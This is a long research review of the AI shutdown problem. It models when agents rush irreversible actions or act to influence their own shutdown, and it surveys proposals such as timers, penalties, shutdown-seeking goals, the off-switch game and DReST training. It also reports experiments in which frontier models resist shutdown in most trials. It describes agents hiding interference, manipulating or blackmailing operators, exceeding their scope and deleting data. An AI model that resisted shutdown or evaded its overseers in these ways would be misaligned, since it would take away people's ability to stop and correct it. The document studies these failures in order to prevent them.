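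## Proposals that put shutdown out of reach or penalise interference

Compensation and POST both change what the agent wants. A simpler approach leaves its goals unchanged and makes its shutdown hard to influence. People can fix the shutdown time themselves, penalise attempts to interfere with the button, or train the agent to dislike interfering. The agent still has a reason to hurry, because it gets nothing if someone stops it partway through Slow.

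### A shutdown time fixed by others

Suppose the agent knows when a timer will stop it and can't reach the timer. It can plan by working backwards from that time. With one or two steps left, it can complete Fast but not Slow, so it deletes the files. With three or more steps left, it has time for Slow, which is worth 10, compared with 6 for Fast.

The agent therefore hurries only on jobs that arrive in the last two steps. If a session lasts 30 steps and a job is equally likely to arrive at any of them, the agent rushes one job in 15. In a session of four steps, it rushes half its jobs. Short sessions give people more chances to review the agent's work, but they also lead to more rushed jobs unless the company stops assigning work that the agent can't finish in time.

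If shutdown comes at a random time instead, and the agent knows it has the same chance h of being stopped in every gap between steps, it faces the same choice with a job that arrives at step 100 as with one that arrives at step 1. It therefore doesn't start to rush as time passes. It chooses Slow for every job if h is below about 0.225, and rushes from the start, choosing Fast for every job, if h is higher.

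OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires a shutdown timer for autonomous work. The model and the user first need a shared understanding of the work's scope, including which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must ask for approval. The timer is part of this scope, and when it runs out, the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. Any sub-agents must work under the same limits and obey the same requests to stop.

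Because the user can confirm a new scope, this timer might only pause the work. Suppose the agent has two steps left and thinks the user will let it continue with probability q. Slow is then worth 10q, so the agent starts on it if q is above 0.6. If q is 0.5, it deletes the files instead, and it would give up to 3 to raise q to 0.9.

OpenAI gives the model a legitimate way to seek more time. The model must not exceed its scope, even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest, but it should tell the user when it can't finish and ask for approval to go further. An honest request leaves the decision with the user and may spare the agent from rushing. In a separate rule, OpenAI tells the model to minimise irreversible side effects and prepare for an abrupt stop, for example by making a backup before an irreversible step.

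### How much notice to give

Suppose that in each gap people decide with probability h to stop the agent, but they always tell it first and then let it run for a fixed number of steps. The agent knows this policy, and deleting the files is still worth 6 if the agent resorts to it later.

With one step's notice, the agent always starts on Slow. If the notice comes after the agent's first step, the agent has two steps of work left but time for only one, so it deletes the files. If the notice comes later or not at all, the agent finishes. Slow is therefore worth 10(1 − h) + 6h, which is more than 6 whenever h is below 1. With two steps' notice, the agent can always finish a job it has started.

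| Notice | What the agent does if h is 0.2 | What the agent does if h is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Starts Slow and finishes 64% of the time; never deletes the files outright | Deletes the files immediately |
| One step | Starts Slow; deletes the files outright 20% of the time | Starts Slow; deletes the files outright 30% of the time |
| Two steps | Always finishes Slow | Always finishes Slow |

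One step's warning helps when h is 0.3, because the agent would otherwise delete the files every time. It makes things worse when h is 0.2. Without warning, the agent would work carefully until someone stopped it, but with one step's warning it has time to delete the files and may not have time to copy them.

Notice should therefore be at least as long as the work the agent has left. Two steps is enough for a job already under way, but a job that arrives after the notice needs three, so the company should stop assigning new jobs once it has given notice. Too little notice also gives the agent an incentive to influence its shutdown. An agent with two steps of work left and one step before shutdown would give up as much as 4 for an extra step. Longer notice removes this incentive for the current job, though an agent that cares about future jobs would still want to keep running.

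Advance notice of shutdown gives an agent time to use any means of influencing the shutdown that people have overlooked. An agent that behaves well only to avoid being shut down also loses its reason to behave well once shutdown is certain. These are reasons to withhold notice, and people who suspect an agent of misconduct should stop it immediately.

Routinely withholding notice, however, prevents the agent from finishing its work or preparing a handover. A well-informed agent will also come to expect sudden shutdowns and plan for them on every job. If h is 0.3, it deletes the files every time, even though 49% of the jobs would have reached step 3 without interruption.

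A company can reduce this drawback by guaranteeing notice for ordinary shutdowns and stopping agents without warning only in emergencies. If the notice is long enough, only the emergency stops give the agent a reason to hurry. With a 2% chance of an emergency stop in each gap, Slow is still worth about 9.6. But if the agent learns that its operators have become suspicious, it will expect an emergency stop and may hurry.

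### Agents whose concern ends with the episode

An episodic agent tries to maximise only the current episode's reward, so it has no incentive to influence whether anyone switches it off afterwards. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes such an agent, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It can only print text on a screen, and at each step the operator types a reply and gives it a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets 0 for each remaining step. There is also a time limit.

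The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room until the episode is over. By then the agent has received all the reward it is trying to maximise, so it gains nothing from power outside the room. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent would eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor doing the same task.

The safety argument works only if the agent believes that outside events can't affect its reward. It might suspect that its true reward is a number stored in the computer's memory, and trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes it. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues bias the agent against models of the world that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. They prove that if the harmful models do need more memory, a strong enough bias will probably lead the agent to settle on harmless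 ones. The design is theoretical, because running the agent would take far too much computing power.

Even so, the agent has a stake in what happens before the episode ends. Suppose the operator would give it 0.6 for a quick answer at step 1, or 1 for a checked answer at step 3. The agent gives the quick answer if fewer than three steps remain, or if it thinks the operator has less than a 60% chance of staying until step 3. It also has a reason to print whatever will keep the operator in the room. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early on that it gets no more reward once the door opens, which would make plans for the outside world pointless. But learning this also gives it an influence incentive and a haste incentive inside the room.

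A rushed answer is usually less dangerous than a rushed deletion, because the operator can check the answer before acting on it. The agent has no reason to lock in any result outside the room, but it also has no reason to avoid permanent harm there. Cohen and colleagues point out that the agent benefits from convincing the operator, whether or not its answer is correct. They think people can learn from faulty answers, and suggest that operators use later episodes to ask for the best arguments against a new proposal. This is reasonable if people can reverse the damage from the faulty answer. They are more concerned about blackmail, where the agent threatens to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. They reply that the agent could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could avoid the damage by doing nothing after leaving.

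Much of this protection comes from the sealed room. An episodic agent with direct access to the company's servers could delete the files at step 1 and collect its reward, which wouldn't depend on whether someone needed them the following week. Developers who use episodic rewards without the room might get an agent indifferent to shutdown after the episode, but it would still have a reason to hurry during it.

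### Penalties for touching the button

Suppose the agent loses D units of utility if it interferes with its shutdown. Slow is still worth 10S and Fast 6, because neither involves interference. The agent therefore switches to Fast when S falls below 0.6, however large D is.

A penalty can cause an agent to hurry when it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose S is 0.49, and the agent can raise it to 0.9 by using resources worth 1 to interfere with the button.

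| Plan | Value with no penalty | Value if D is 1 | Value if D is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone and choose Slow | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Leave the button alone and choose Fast | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Interfere, then choose Slow | 8 | 7 | 3 |

Without a penalty, the agent interferes and then copies the files carefully. If D is more than 2, it leaves the button alone and deletes the files. The company should still want the penalty, because an agent that can block its own shutdown could do much greater damage. But a tester who recorded only attempts to interfere would see an improvement and miss the loss of the files.

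The penalty's effect also depends on people noticing the interference. If they notice half the attempts, a penalty of 4 reduces the expected value of interfering by only 2, and the agent has a reason to hide what it does. A penalty that applies at a later step won't deter an agent from causing its own shutdown, because the agent will already have stopped.

For impatient agents, Thornley says the key question is whether people can always ensure that interfering with shutdown would require the agent to give up more than it is willing to. The same question applies to penalties if the agent's work becomes more valuable.

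### Training an aversion to resisting shutdown

A trained aversion to interference could deter the agent even when nobody would notice it. Thornley regards a reliable aversion as a second line of defence, after training agents to do what people want in general. He thinks both are worth trying but gives four reasons they might fail. Developers might reward the wrong behaviour. Even if the rewards are right, the agent might learn the wrong lesson from them. Developers can't check what it has learned, and it might start working against them partway through training.

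Thornley's earlier paper illustrates the second problem. Developers put an agent in a situation where it can block someone's access to the shutdown button, and reward it for leaving the way clear until it does so every time. It might have learned never to obstruct a shutdown, or only to avoid that one method. In the second case, it could still set up a decoy button, make threats or get another agent to block the way. Developers can train it to avoid each of these methods, but they can't be sure it will avoid the ones they haven't thought of. Thornley adds that a patient agent may be willing to use considerable resources to find new methods.

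The aversion would also have to work in many situations, because Thornley's second theorem implies that a useful agent will often care whether it is shut down. Suppose an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and independent of the other options available, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs. In the remaining 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, which may give it a reason to influence when it stops.

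Training could also make the aversion too broad. People are less likely to shut down an agent that does good work, so an agent that avoided anything making shutdown less likely would have a reason to work badly. So the agent has to distinguish satisfying its user from manipulating her.

OpenAI has to make a similar distinction. It forbids its models to adopt self-preservation or evading shutdown as a goal, but lets them consider either one strictly as a means to following legitimate instructions. This exception could be dangerous on its own, because the usual argument that agents will resist shutdown is that self-preservation helps them achieve other goals. The separate rule against exceeding the agreed scope helps, because it bars the model from extending its own timer to finish a task.

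Suppose that training succeeds completely, and the agent never interferes with its shutdown by any method, however much it would gain. In the price test, it would refuse every offer of influence. But it would still value Slow at 10S and Fast at 6. If S were 0.49, it would delete the files and then let people shut it down. The threshold would stay at 0.6 because deleting the files doesn't interfere with shutdown.

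Developers could try to extend the aversion to anything that makes a shutdown less effective at preventing harm. But saving work every five minutes, which people usually want agents to do, also makes a shutdown matter less to the agent's task. To tell these cases apart, the agent would have to consider whether people could reverse a result and whether they would want to, so developers would do better to penalise irreversible actions separately.

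### Owners who expect nationalisation

Economists have studied a similar incentive to hurry. In 1975, Ngo Van Long analysed how the owner of a natural resource, such as an oilfield, would act if they expected the government to nationalise it at an unknown time. The owner can't affect the timing but could lose any oil still in the ground, so they initially extract it faster than an owner who faces no such risk.

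The effect is easiest to see when extraction costs nothing and the risk is constant. An owner in a competitive market who faces no risk will leave oil in the ground only if they expect its price to rise at least as fast as the interest rate. If the government might take the oil without compensation, the price has to rise at the interest rate plus the hazard rate of nationalisation. With an interest rate of 4% a year and a hazard rate of 10%, that is about 14% a year.

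Konrad and colleagues (1994), in *Resource Extraction and the Threat of Possible Expropriation*, show that Long's result depends critically on the owner having a relatively safe place to invest the proceeds. If the government could seize the money as easily as the oil, selling the oil sooner wouldn't protect the owner's wealth.

The same is true of an agent. Fast is attractive when S is low because the agent keeps its 6 even if someone stops it. If people could always reverse Fast after an early shutdown, and the agent cared about that, Fast would be worth only 6S, and Slow would be better whenever S was above 0. But the agent might then look for a result that people couldn't reverse, much as an owner might move money abroad.

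The comparison is less useful when the owner has to invest before it can extract anything. The threat of nationalisation also discourages owners from exploring for oil and drilling new wells, so overall it could either speed up or slow down extraction. Fast needs no preparation, so a higher risk of shutdown only makes it more attractive relative to Slow. If the agent needed an extra step to prepare for the deletion, and Fast yielded its 6 at step 2, the agent wouldn't switch to Fast until the chance of shutdown in each gap rose above 0.4.

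## Agents that want shutdown and agents that defer to humans about it

Penalizing an agent for touching its shutdown button doesn't reduce what it loses from an early stop, so it still hurries. Some designers instead try to make shutdown valuable to the agent, by making it want to be shut down or by having it treat a human's decision to stop it as evidence that its plan was bad.

### An agent whose only goal is shutdown

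*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes building agents whose single final goal is to be shut down. Such an agent would press its own off-switch at once if it could, so people would block its access to the switch until it completed tasks. For example, they might lock the switch in a safe that opens with a cryptographic code. The agent would then have to do the work unless it learned to hack the safe, in which case it would shut itself down. Its goal would therefore act as a tripwire for hacking, an ability that people were worried about.

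Goldstein and Robinson give two other reasons for giving an agent the goal of shutting down. First, shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing. It could be defined as computing use below a threshold, for instance, and developers could train for it by rewarding an agent each time it presses a shutdown button. Second, an agent that has shut down can't keep using up resources that people need. An agent with an ordinary goal may never stop working on it. After making a thousand paperclips, it could keep recounting them or making spares to be surer that it had succeeded.

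Martin, Everitt and Hutter described a similar agent in 2016. Its rewards are negative until it shuts down and zero afterwards, so it tries to shut down immediately. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, call such an agent fairly safe but not very useful.

Suppose an agent loses 1 unit of utility for every step it runs and cares about nothing else. In the plan test, neither Fast nor Slow affects when the agent stops, so both involve the same expected number of steps, whatever the chance of early shutdown. Raising that chance gives the agent no reason to delete the files, so it has no haste incentive. It also has no reason to be careful with the files, so it might pick either plan.

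The price test gives a different result. This agent values only a shorter run, so the tester has to make it risk a longer one. Suppose its session will end at step 30, and the tester offers a lever that usually stops the agent after step 1 but sometimes fails and extends the session to step 60. The agent accepts if the chance of failure is below about 49%, so it has a strong incentive to cause shutdown. It accepts because it cares how soon shutdown comes. An agent that only wanted to be shut down eventually, and was sure it would be, would not take that risk.

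An agent that wants shutdown can do the same damage as one that hurries. It has a reason to delete the archive if doing so would alarm the operators enough to make them stop the agent. Anyone running the plan test therefore has to make sure that choosing Fast doesn't itself bring shutdown closer.

### When shutdown is the reward for a task

In Goldstein and Robinson's design, the agent wants to be shut down and has to earn it. If the company shuts it down as soon as the disks are clear, shutdown comes after step 1 under Fast and after step 3 under Slow, so the agent chooses Fast. This is impatience, because the agent would delete the files even if nothing else could stop it.

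The agent gains less from choosing Fast as early shutdown becomes more likely, whereas an incentive to hurry would grow with that risk. With no such risk, Slow keeps the agent running for two more steps than Fast. If a random device has a 30% chance of stopping it in each gap between steps, Slow adds only 1.19 steps on average, and at 50% it adds 0.75.

The company can make the agent careful by changing when it shuts the agent down. Goldstein and Robinson say that doing what people ask should be the agent's easiest path to shutdown. Suppose the company checks for copies and, if the agent has deleted the files outright, keeps it running until step 4 while it investigates. Slow now brings shutdown sooner, so the agent chooses Slow unless the device is certain to stop the agent in the first gap. This works only if the check is reliable, because an agent that could fake the copies at step 1 would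 do that instead.

The agent can again have a reason to hurry if some kinds of stop don't give it what it wants. Suppose it wants permanent shutdown and doesn't mind how long that takes. The company will shut it down permanently if it clears the disks, but a temporary pause before then cancels the deal. The company also accepts an outright deletion as finished work only 60% of the time, so Fast leads to permanent shutdown with probability 0.6, while Slow leads to it with probability S. The agent switches to Fast when S falls below 0.6, exactly as an ordinary maximiser does, and it also has a reason to prevent the pause.

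Goldstein and Robinson note that an agent that wants temporary shutdown might first set up cyber defences so that nobody can disable it permanently. They think this form of lock-in is more likely if the agent also has a secondary goal to return to.

### The worry about manipulation

Soares and colleagues objected that an agent that wants to be shut down will manipulate people into doing it. Goldstein and Robinson separate the concern that the manipulation might harm people from the concern that it might succeed so often that the agent does little work. They treat both as problems with the agent's surroundings that developers can correct.

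Goldstein and Robinson give the example of an agent that is supposed to draw cute animals but produces disturbing pictures so that people will turn it off, which they do. The developers can then adjust the next version so that it gains less from misbehaving than from working. One method is a "slow shutdown", in which they cut the agent's computing power until it is almost off and can no longer manipulate anyone or hasten its shutdown. An agent that expects this response may find that doing its job is the better way to get shut down. Goldstein and Robinson add that a decisive objection would have to show that no possible environment makes working more rewarding for the agent than misbehaving.

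Like Thornley's plan to retrain his agents after a mistake, this works for disturbing pictures but not for irreversible damage. A slow shutdown also requires people to leave a misbehaving agent partly on. If its behaviour is alarming enough, they may decide this is too risky and stop it at once. That is what the agent wanted, so it has the most to gain from the most frightening acts.

Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge several other dangers. An agent with access to a bomb might destroy itself along with many people. One that regards its copies as part of itself might try to destroy them all. An agent might try to disempower people before attempting shutdown, for fear that a failed attempt would be its last chance. They reply that a reasonable attempt at shutdown would be more reliable than a fight, and that people who noticed the fight could simply let the agent shut down.

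The argument about helper agents is less convincing. An agent that earns shutdown by making paperclips might build helpers to speed up the work. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to build safe ones, because it would worry about their failures just as human designers do. But the agent has reason to worry only about failures that could delay its own shutdown, not about what the helpers do afterwards.

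They also concede that the agent may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because losing the goal would make it less likely to shut down. People could stop such an agent but might not be able to correct it. One use they suggest for shutdown-seeking agents is testing the development process before developers build agents with other goals, though the deployed agents would then have no tripwire.

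### The off-switch game

An agent can also accept shutdown because it trusts the person who orders it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what the human wants. The robot can bypass the human and act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), chance first determines what the action is worth, and the human knows the result but the robot doesn't.

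Suppose an agent proposes to delete old files. Deleting them is worth 6 to the company if they are clutter, but −20 if they include the only copy of something the company needs. The agent thinks the two cases are equally likely, and a human will press the button if the deletion is bad.

- Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−20) = −7.
- Waiting is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.

The agent therefore waits for the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be good or bad, even if it is almost sure the action is good, because the human's decision gives it useful information and waiting has no downside.

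In the price test, this agent gives up nothing to block the button, because each press saves the company 20. But if the button were broken, the agent would give up to 3 to repair it, since without a working button its best option is to switch itself off. This is an influence incentive by the strict definition, but the repair restores human control. The tester therefore has to record what a lever does as well as how much the agent would give up for it.

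### When shutdown has nothing to do with the work

The result requires the button press to be related to the value of the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a human who presses the button for a reason with a bolt of lightning. If a random event like lightning decides whether the robot stops, the robot learns nothing by waiting and can only miss the chance to take a good action.

Suppose the agent is sure that the deletion is worth 6, but there is a 0.7 probability that a budget cut will end the project while it waits. Acting now is worth 6 and waiting is worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, so the agent deletes the files immediately. It has a haste incentive even though it wants only what the company wants. The company should be glad that the agent hurried if it is right about the files, but the same haste is dangerous if the agent is equally sure and wrong.

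If there is instead a 0.7 probability that the human will stop the agent because the deletion is bad, waiting is still worth 1.8, but acting at once is worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × (−20) = −12.2, so the agent waits. The chance of shutdown is the same in both cases and only the reason differs, so a tester who raises the odds of shutdown without giving a reason can't tell which case the agent thinks it is in.

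Real cases probably combine the two. The table shows the highest risk of a budget cut at which the agent still waits for the human's answer.

| Chance that the deletion is harmless | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if no cut is possible | The agent acts at once if the chance of a cut is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −7 | 3 | Never acts at once |
| 90% | 3.4 | 5.4 | 37% |
| 99% | 5.74 | 5.94 | about 3% |
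| 100% | 6 | 6 | 0% |

The more confident the agent is that the deletion is harmless, the smaller the risk of a cut that makes it hurry. It may also try to influence a shutdown unrelated to its work. If it is 90% sure that the deletion is harmless and the chance of a cut is 50%, its best option is to act at once, which is worth 3.4. But it would give up as much as 2 to have the cut cancelled, because it could then wait for the human's answer.

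The off-switch game can't separate these two responses, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a single option for disabling the switch and for acting without asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly treats any failure to defer as disabling the switch. But an agent that deletes the files before anyone looks at its proposal hasn't touched the switch. To apply both tests, we need to split that single option in two. In the first budget-cut example, suppose the agent could cancel the cut and then wait, for a payoff of 5 after subtracting 1 for cancelling. It would still prefer to delete the files at once for 6.

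### Neth's objections

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that people make mistakes. In their example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off-switch. A robot that is sure what an action is worth has no reason to wait for someone who might get it wrong. Whether a robot waits therefore depends on how its uncertainty compares with the human's unreliability. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* finds that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational human has to be uncertain to leave its switch alone. Designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible, though, because it would then be no good at choosing which actions to propose.

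*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a small change can overturn the result. A robot, Rob, must decide whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking first has an expected value of 40.5, because there is a 10% chance that she would dislike the hotel and say no.

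Suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε. If ε is above about 1.2%, this is less than the 40 that booking the hotel without asking is worth, so Rob books it without asking. A chance of about 1.2% that some unrelated event stops Rob while it waits has the same effect. A confident agent gains so little by asking that a small risk of either kind makes it act without asking.

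Neth agrees that it is reasonable for Rob to ignore an unreliable answer, provided Rob's initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But the game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify people's preferences correctly, and specifying the right initial beliefs is presumably just as hard. Neth gives the example of a plan that would stop climate change but turn the sky permanently orange. If Rob is confident enough that people would approve, it carries out the plan without asking.

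Neth also objects that some agents don't value information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an expected utility maximiser expect to do worse, as long as the agent is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn, because the evidence might mislead them. Perfect updating also requires an impractical amount of computation, and a capable agent would realise that its own updating could go wrong.

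Even an agent that values information may not defer. If Alice's answers are misleading 2% of the time, Rob loses nothing by listening to her, but it will book the hotel whatever she says. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also mention that a robot with another way to learn what the human wants might disable its off switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

Neth shows that the guarantee fails, but not how often a real agent would act without asking. He argues that misleading signals are common and that a single irreversible mistake could be catastrophic. So it is reasonable to ask anyone who proposes such an agent how confident it will be, how often it will misread people, and how likely it is to be stopped for unrelated reasons.

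*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* recommends giving shutdown commands strict priority over every other task, so that no amount of useful work could outweigh obeying one. This would help only after a command had arrived.

### What a shutdown request changes

Thorstad argues that there are two ways a shutdown request can lead an agent that cares about people to give up on Prevent.

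A serious shutdown request can change the agent's beliefs, because it is evidence that carrying on could have terrible results. The agent may then prefer to be off. All of Thornley's conditions can still hold, but they now lead the agent to choose Cause instead of Prevent.

It can also change what the agent prefers to do. An agent that respects people's wishes cares whether it tries to block the button after they have asked it to stop, even if the attempt makes no difference to what happens next, so it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thorstad concludes that anyone who expects agents to resist an emphatic warning of catastrophe must assume that the agents will badly misunderstand human preferences or care little about them, and should defend that assumption.

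His point about beliefs implies that people who suspect an agent is about to do harm should tell it so when they ask it to stop. Otherwise, the request may make it hurry. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that deleting the files is harmless, so acting at once is worth 3.4. If a request to stop reduces its confidence to 50%, acting is worth −7 and it leaves the files alone. If people explain only that the money is running out, the agent is still 90% sure, and now sees a 70% chance that the project will end before anyone answers its proposal. Waiting is then worth only 1.62, so it deletes the files in the time it has left.

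An agent's respect for requests restrains it less before anyone has made one. Suppose the agent gains 6 by deleting the files and would lose 8 by disobeying a request. Once people have asked it to stop, it obeys. But if it thinks they might ask at the next step, it does better to delete the files now, before there is a request to disobey. Preventing this would require the agent to care about what people would ask if they knew its plans, as well as what they have already asked.

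### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt call their combination of obedience, vigilance and caution shutdown instructability. The exact conditions don't depend on the agent's motives:

1. **Obedience:** if someone intervened to make the human request shutdown, the agent and any subagents would shut down with probability 1.
2. **Vigilance:** with probability 1, the human requests shutdown whenever, given what the human has observed, letting the agent proceed has lower expected utility for the human than shutting it down.
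3. **Caution:** if the agent shut down in every case, whatever the human requested, the human's expected utility would be at least 0, the neutral level.

Together, these conditions ensure that the human's expected utility is at least 0. Whenever proceeding would be worse than stopping, the human asks the agent to stop and it does. The agent's policy is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, and the caution condition requires that always shutting down be worth at least 0.

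All three conditions limit what the agent does before the shutdown command. Obedience rules out building subagents that won't stop, and vigilance rules out hiding what the human needs to know, but only caution limits other kinds of damage. Without caution, an agent could delete an archive, report the deletion honestly, and shut down as soon as someone asked.

In the file example, if the deletion has an even chance of being harmless, an agent that deletes the files and then shuts down leaves the company with −7 on average, which violates caution. If the deletion is 90% likely to be harmless, the average is 3.4, which satisfies caution, although asking first would be worth 5.4. Gunter and colleagues paraphrase caution as a requirement that shutting down is never harmful, but the formal definition applies only to the average, so it permits a one-in-ten chance of losing 20.

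None of the three conditions includes the odds of shutdown, so an agent can meet them all and still switch from Slow to Fast when S falls, as long as the deletion doesn't leave the company below the neutral level on average. The agent could also offset permanent damage by doing enough good elsewhere. Carey and Everitt give a similar example, in which an agent cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power.

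They also prove that obedience and vigilance are equivalent to a form of human control called non-obstruction. A non-obstructive agent would leave people at least as well off as if it had shut down, even if their values changed and their requests changed with them, as long as the change didn't undermine their vigilance. This result doesn't depend on caution, because the comparison is with a shutdown that comes after the agent's first decision. If the agent has already deleted the archive, the archive is lost whether or not the agent then shuts down, so the agent can still be non-obstructive.

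Carey and Everitt's algorithm has the agent pursue its goal subject to all three conditions. They admit that designers who knew enough about people's values to apply it directly could simply build an agent to serve those values. They suggest that penalties on large or irreversible effects might substitute for the caution condition.

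## Measuring the two incentives in trained systems

A tester has to infer a trained system's preferences from what it does. Most shutdown experiments study the incentive to influence shutdown. Researchers either give a system a way to postpone its shutdown or tell it to stop and check whether it obeys. The closest evidence on the incentive to hurry comes from research on time limits and deadlines.

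### Training agents to choose run lengths at random

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues trained simple agents to satisfy POST, the condition that an agent has no preference between runs of different lengths. Each agent moves around a gridworld, a small board of squares, and collects coins. In their main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds four more. The most valuable coin it can collect is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long run.

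An agent that simply earns the value of its coins learns to press the button almost every time. Thornley and colleagues instead used a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), which shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same run length. The agent plays the same board many times in a row, and its reward for a coin is

0.9^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current run, N is how many earlier runs had the same length, and k is how many lengths are available. The coin is worth c, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length.

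If the agent has played four long runs and no short ones, (i − 1)/k is 2 on the fifth run. A coin in another long run then earns 0.81 times c/m, while a coin in a short run earns about 1.23 times c/m. The agent can't tell how many runs it has played, so it can't alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that its best policy is to choose each length equally often and collect as much as it can in the time it has.

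Each agent received two scores. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how random its choice of length is, from 0 if it always picks the same one to 1 if it splits evenly between two. The DReST agents scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, while agents with an ordinary reward scored 0.20 and 0.94. The method also worked fairly well when the designers didn't adjust for the value of the coins. With one coin worth 1 and the other worth anything from 0.1 to 10, neutrality stayed above 0.5.

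The neutrality score measures choices between runs of known length. It doesn't show whether an agent would give something up to change the odds of a longer run, because these boards involve no chance. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that is neutral between known lengths should also be unwilling to make that sacrifice, but they left the test for later work.

The gridworlds couldn't have revealed haste either. The agent chooses how long the run lasts, and none of the coins requires a step that anyone would want to undo. In a short run it takes the smaller coin, but only because it can't reach the larger one. Thornley and colleagues add that trainers can use an ordinary discount factor to make such agents finish tasks sooner, but this would make them impatient rather than hasty.

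### The same training in language models

Cullen and colleagues extended DReST to neural networks. Their gridworld agents were 11% or 17% more useful on unfamiliar boards than conventionally trained agents, depending on the training algorithm. The researchers suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training boards too closely.

They also fine-tuned four language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. Each training prompt described a task to be scored from 0 to 10 and had the model choose when it would be shut down and how good its work would be. After training, the models' neutrality scores were between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 for models trained on the same prompts with a conventional reward. Usefulness was at least 0.99 in both groups.

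The next test roughly measured whether a model would give up points to make a late shutdown more likely. In one prompt, a model has to summarise a legal case. It has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, which would give its summary a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, which would give it a 9. It can spend time on a script that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but this lowers the score by 2 whether shutdown is early or late. The script increases the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximises its expected score will write it. A model that is neutral about when it shuts down won't, because it would lose 2 points whenever shutdown came.

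| Model | Paid to influence shutdown: conventional training | Paid: DReST training | Paid when the gain was small: conventional training | Paid when the gain was small: DReST training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

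DReST lowered the share of answers that influenced shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points on the main test, and by 17 to 27 points when the gain in expected score was small. This effect carried over to a kind of choice the models had never seen in training. But most answers on the main test still gave up points for a later shutdown, so the training weakened the influence incentive without removing it.

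The results suggest that DReST doesn't just make models answer more randomly. Random answers would pull the rates towards 50%, but two of the models fell below 50% when the gain was small. On control questions, the DReST models influenced shutdown in at least 95% of answers when doing so improved their work, and gave up points for an earlier shutdown in at most 2.4%. Cullen and colleagues reran the language-model experiments in October 2026 using prompts with the options in both orders, after finding that option order had partly driven some of their earlier results.

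These prompts can't detect haste, because the model only decides whether to change the odds of shutdown. Replacing the script with a choice between a quick summary and a careful one, scored like Fast and Slow, would turn them into a plan test. Testing for irreversible haste as well would require a task with a quick option that nobody could undo, since people can always rewrite a summary.

### Shutdown resistance in thirteen models

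*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials in which thirteen language models could act on their shutdown instead of only answering questions about it. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, and partway through it learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and went on to answer later problems.

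According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction said that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of trials. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, an earlier account of this work, also reports that clearer wording reduced resistance without always ending it. Schlatter and colleagues found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message.

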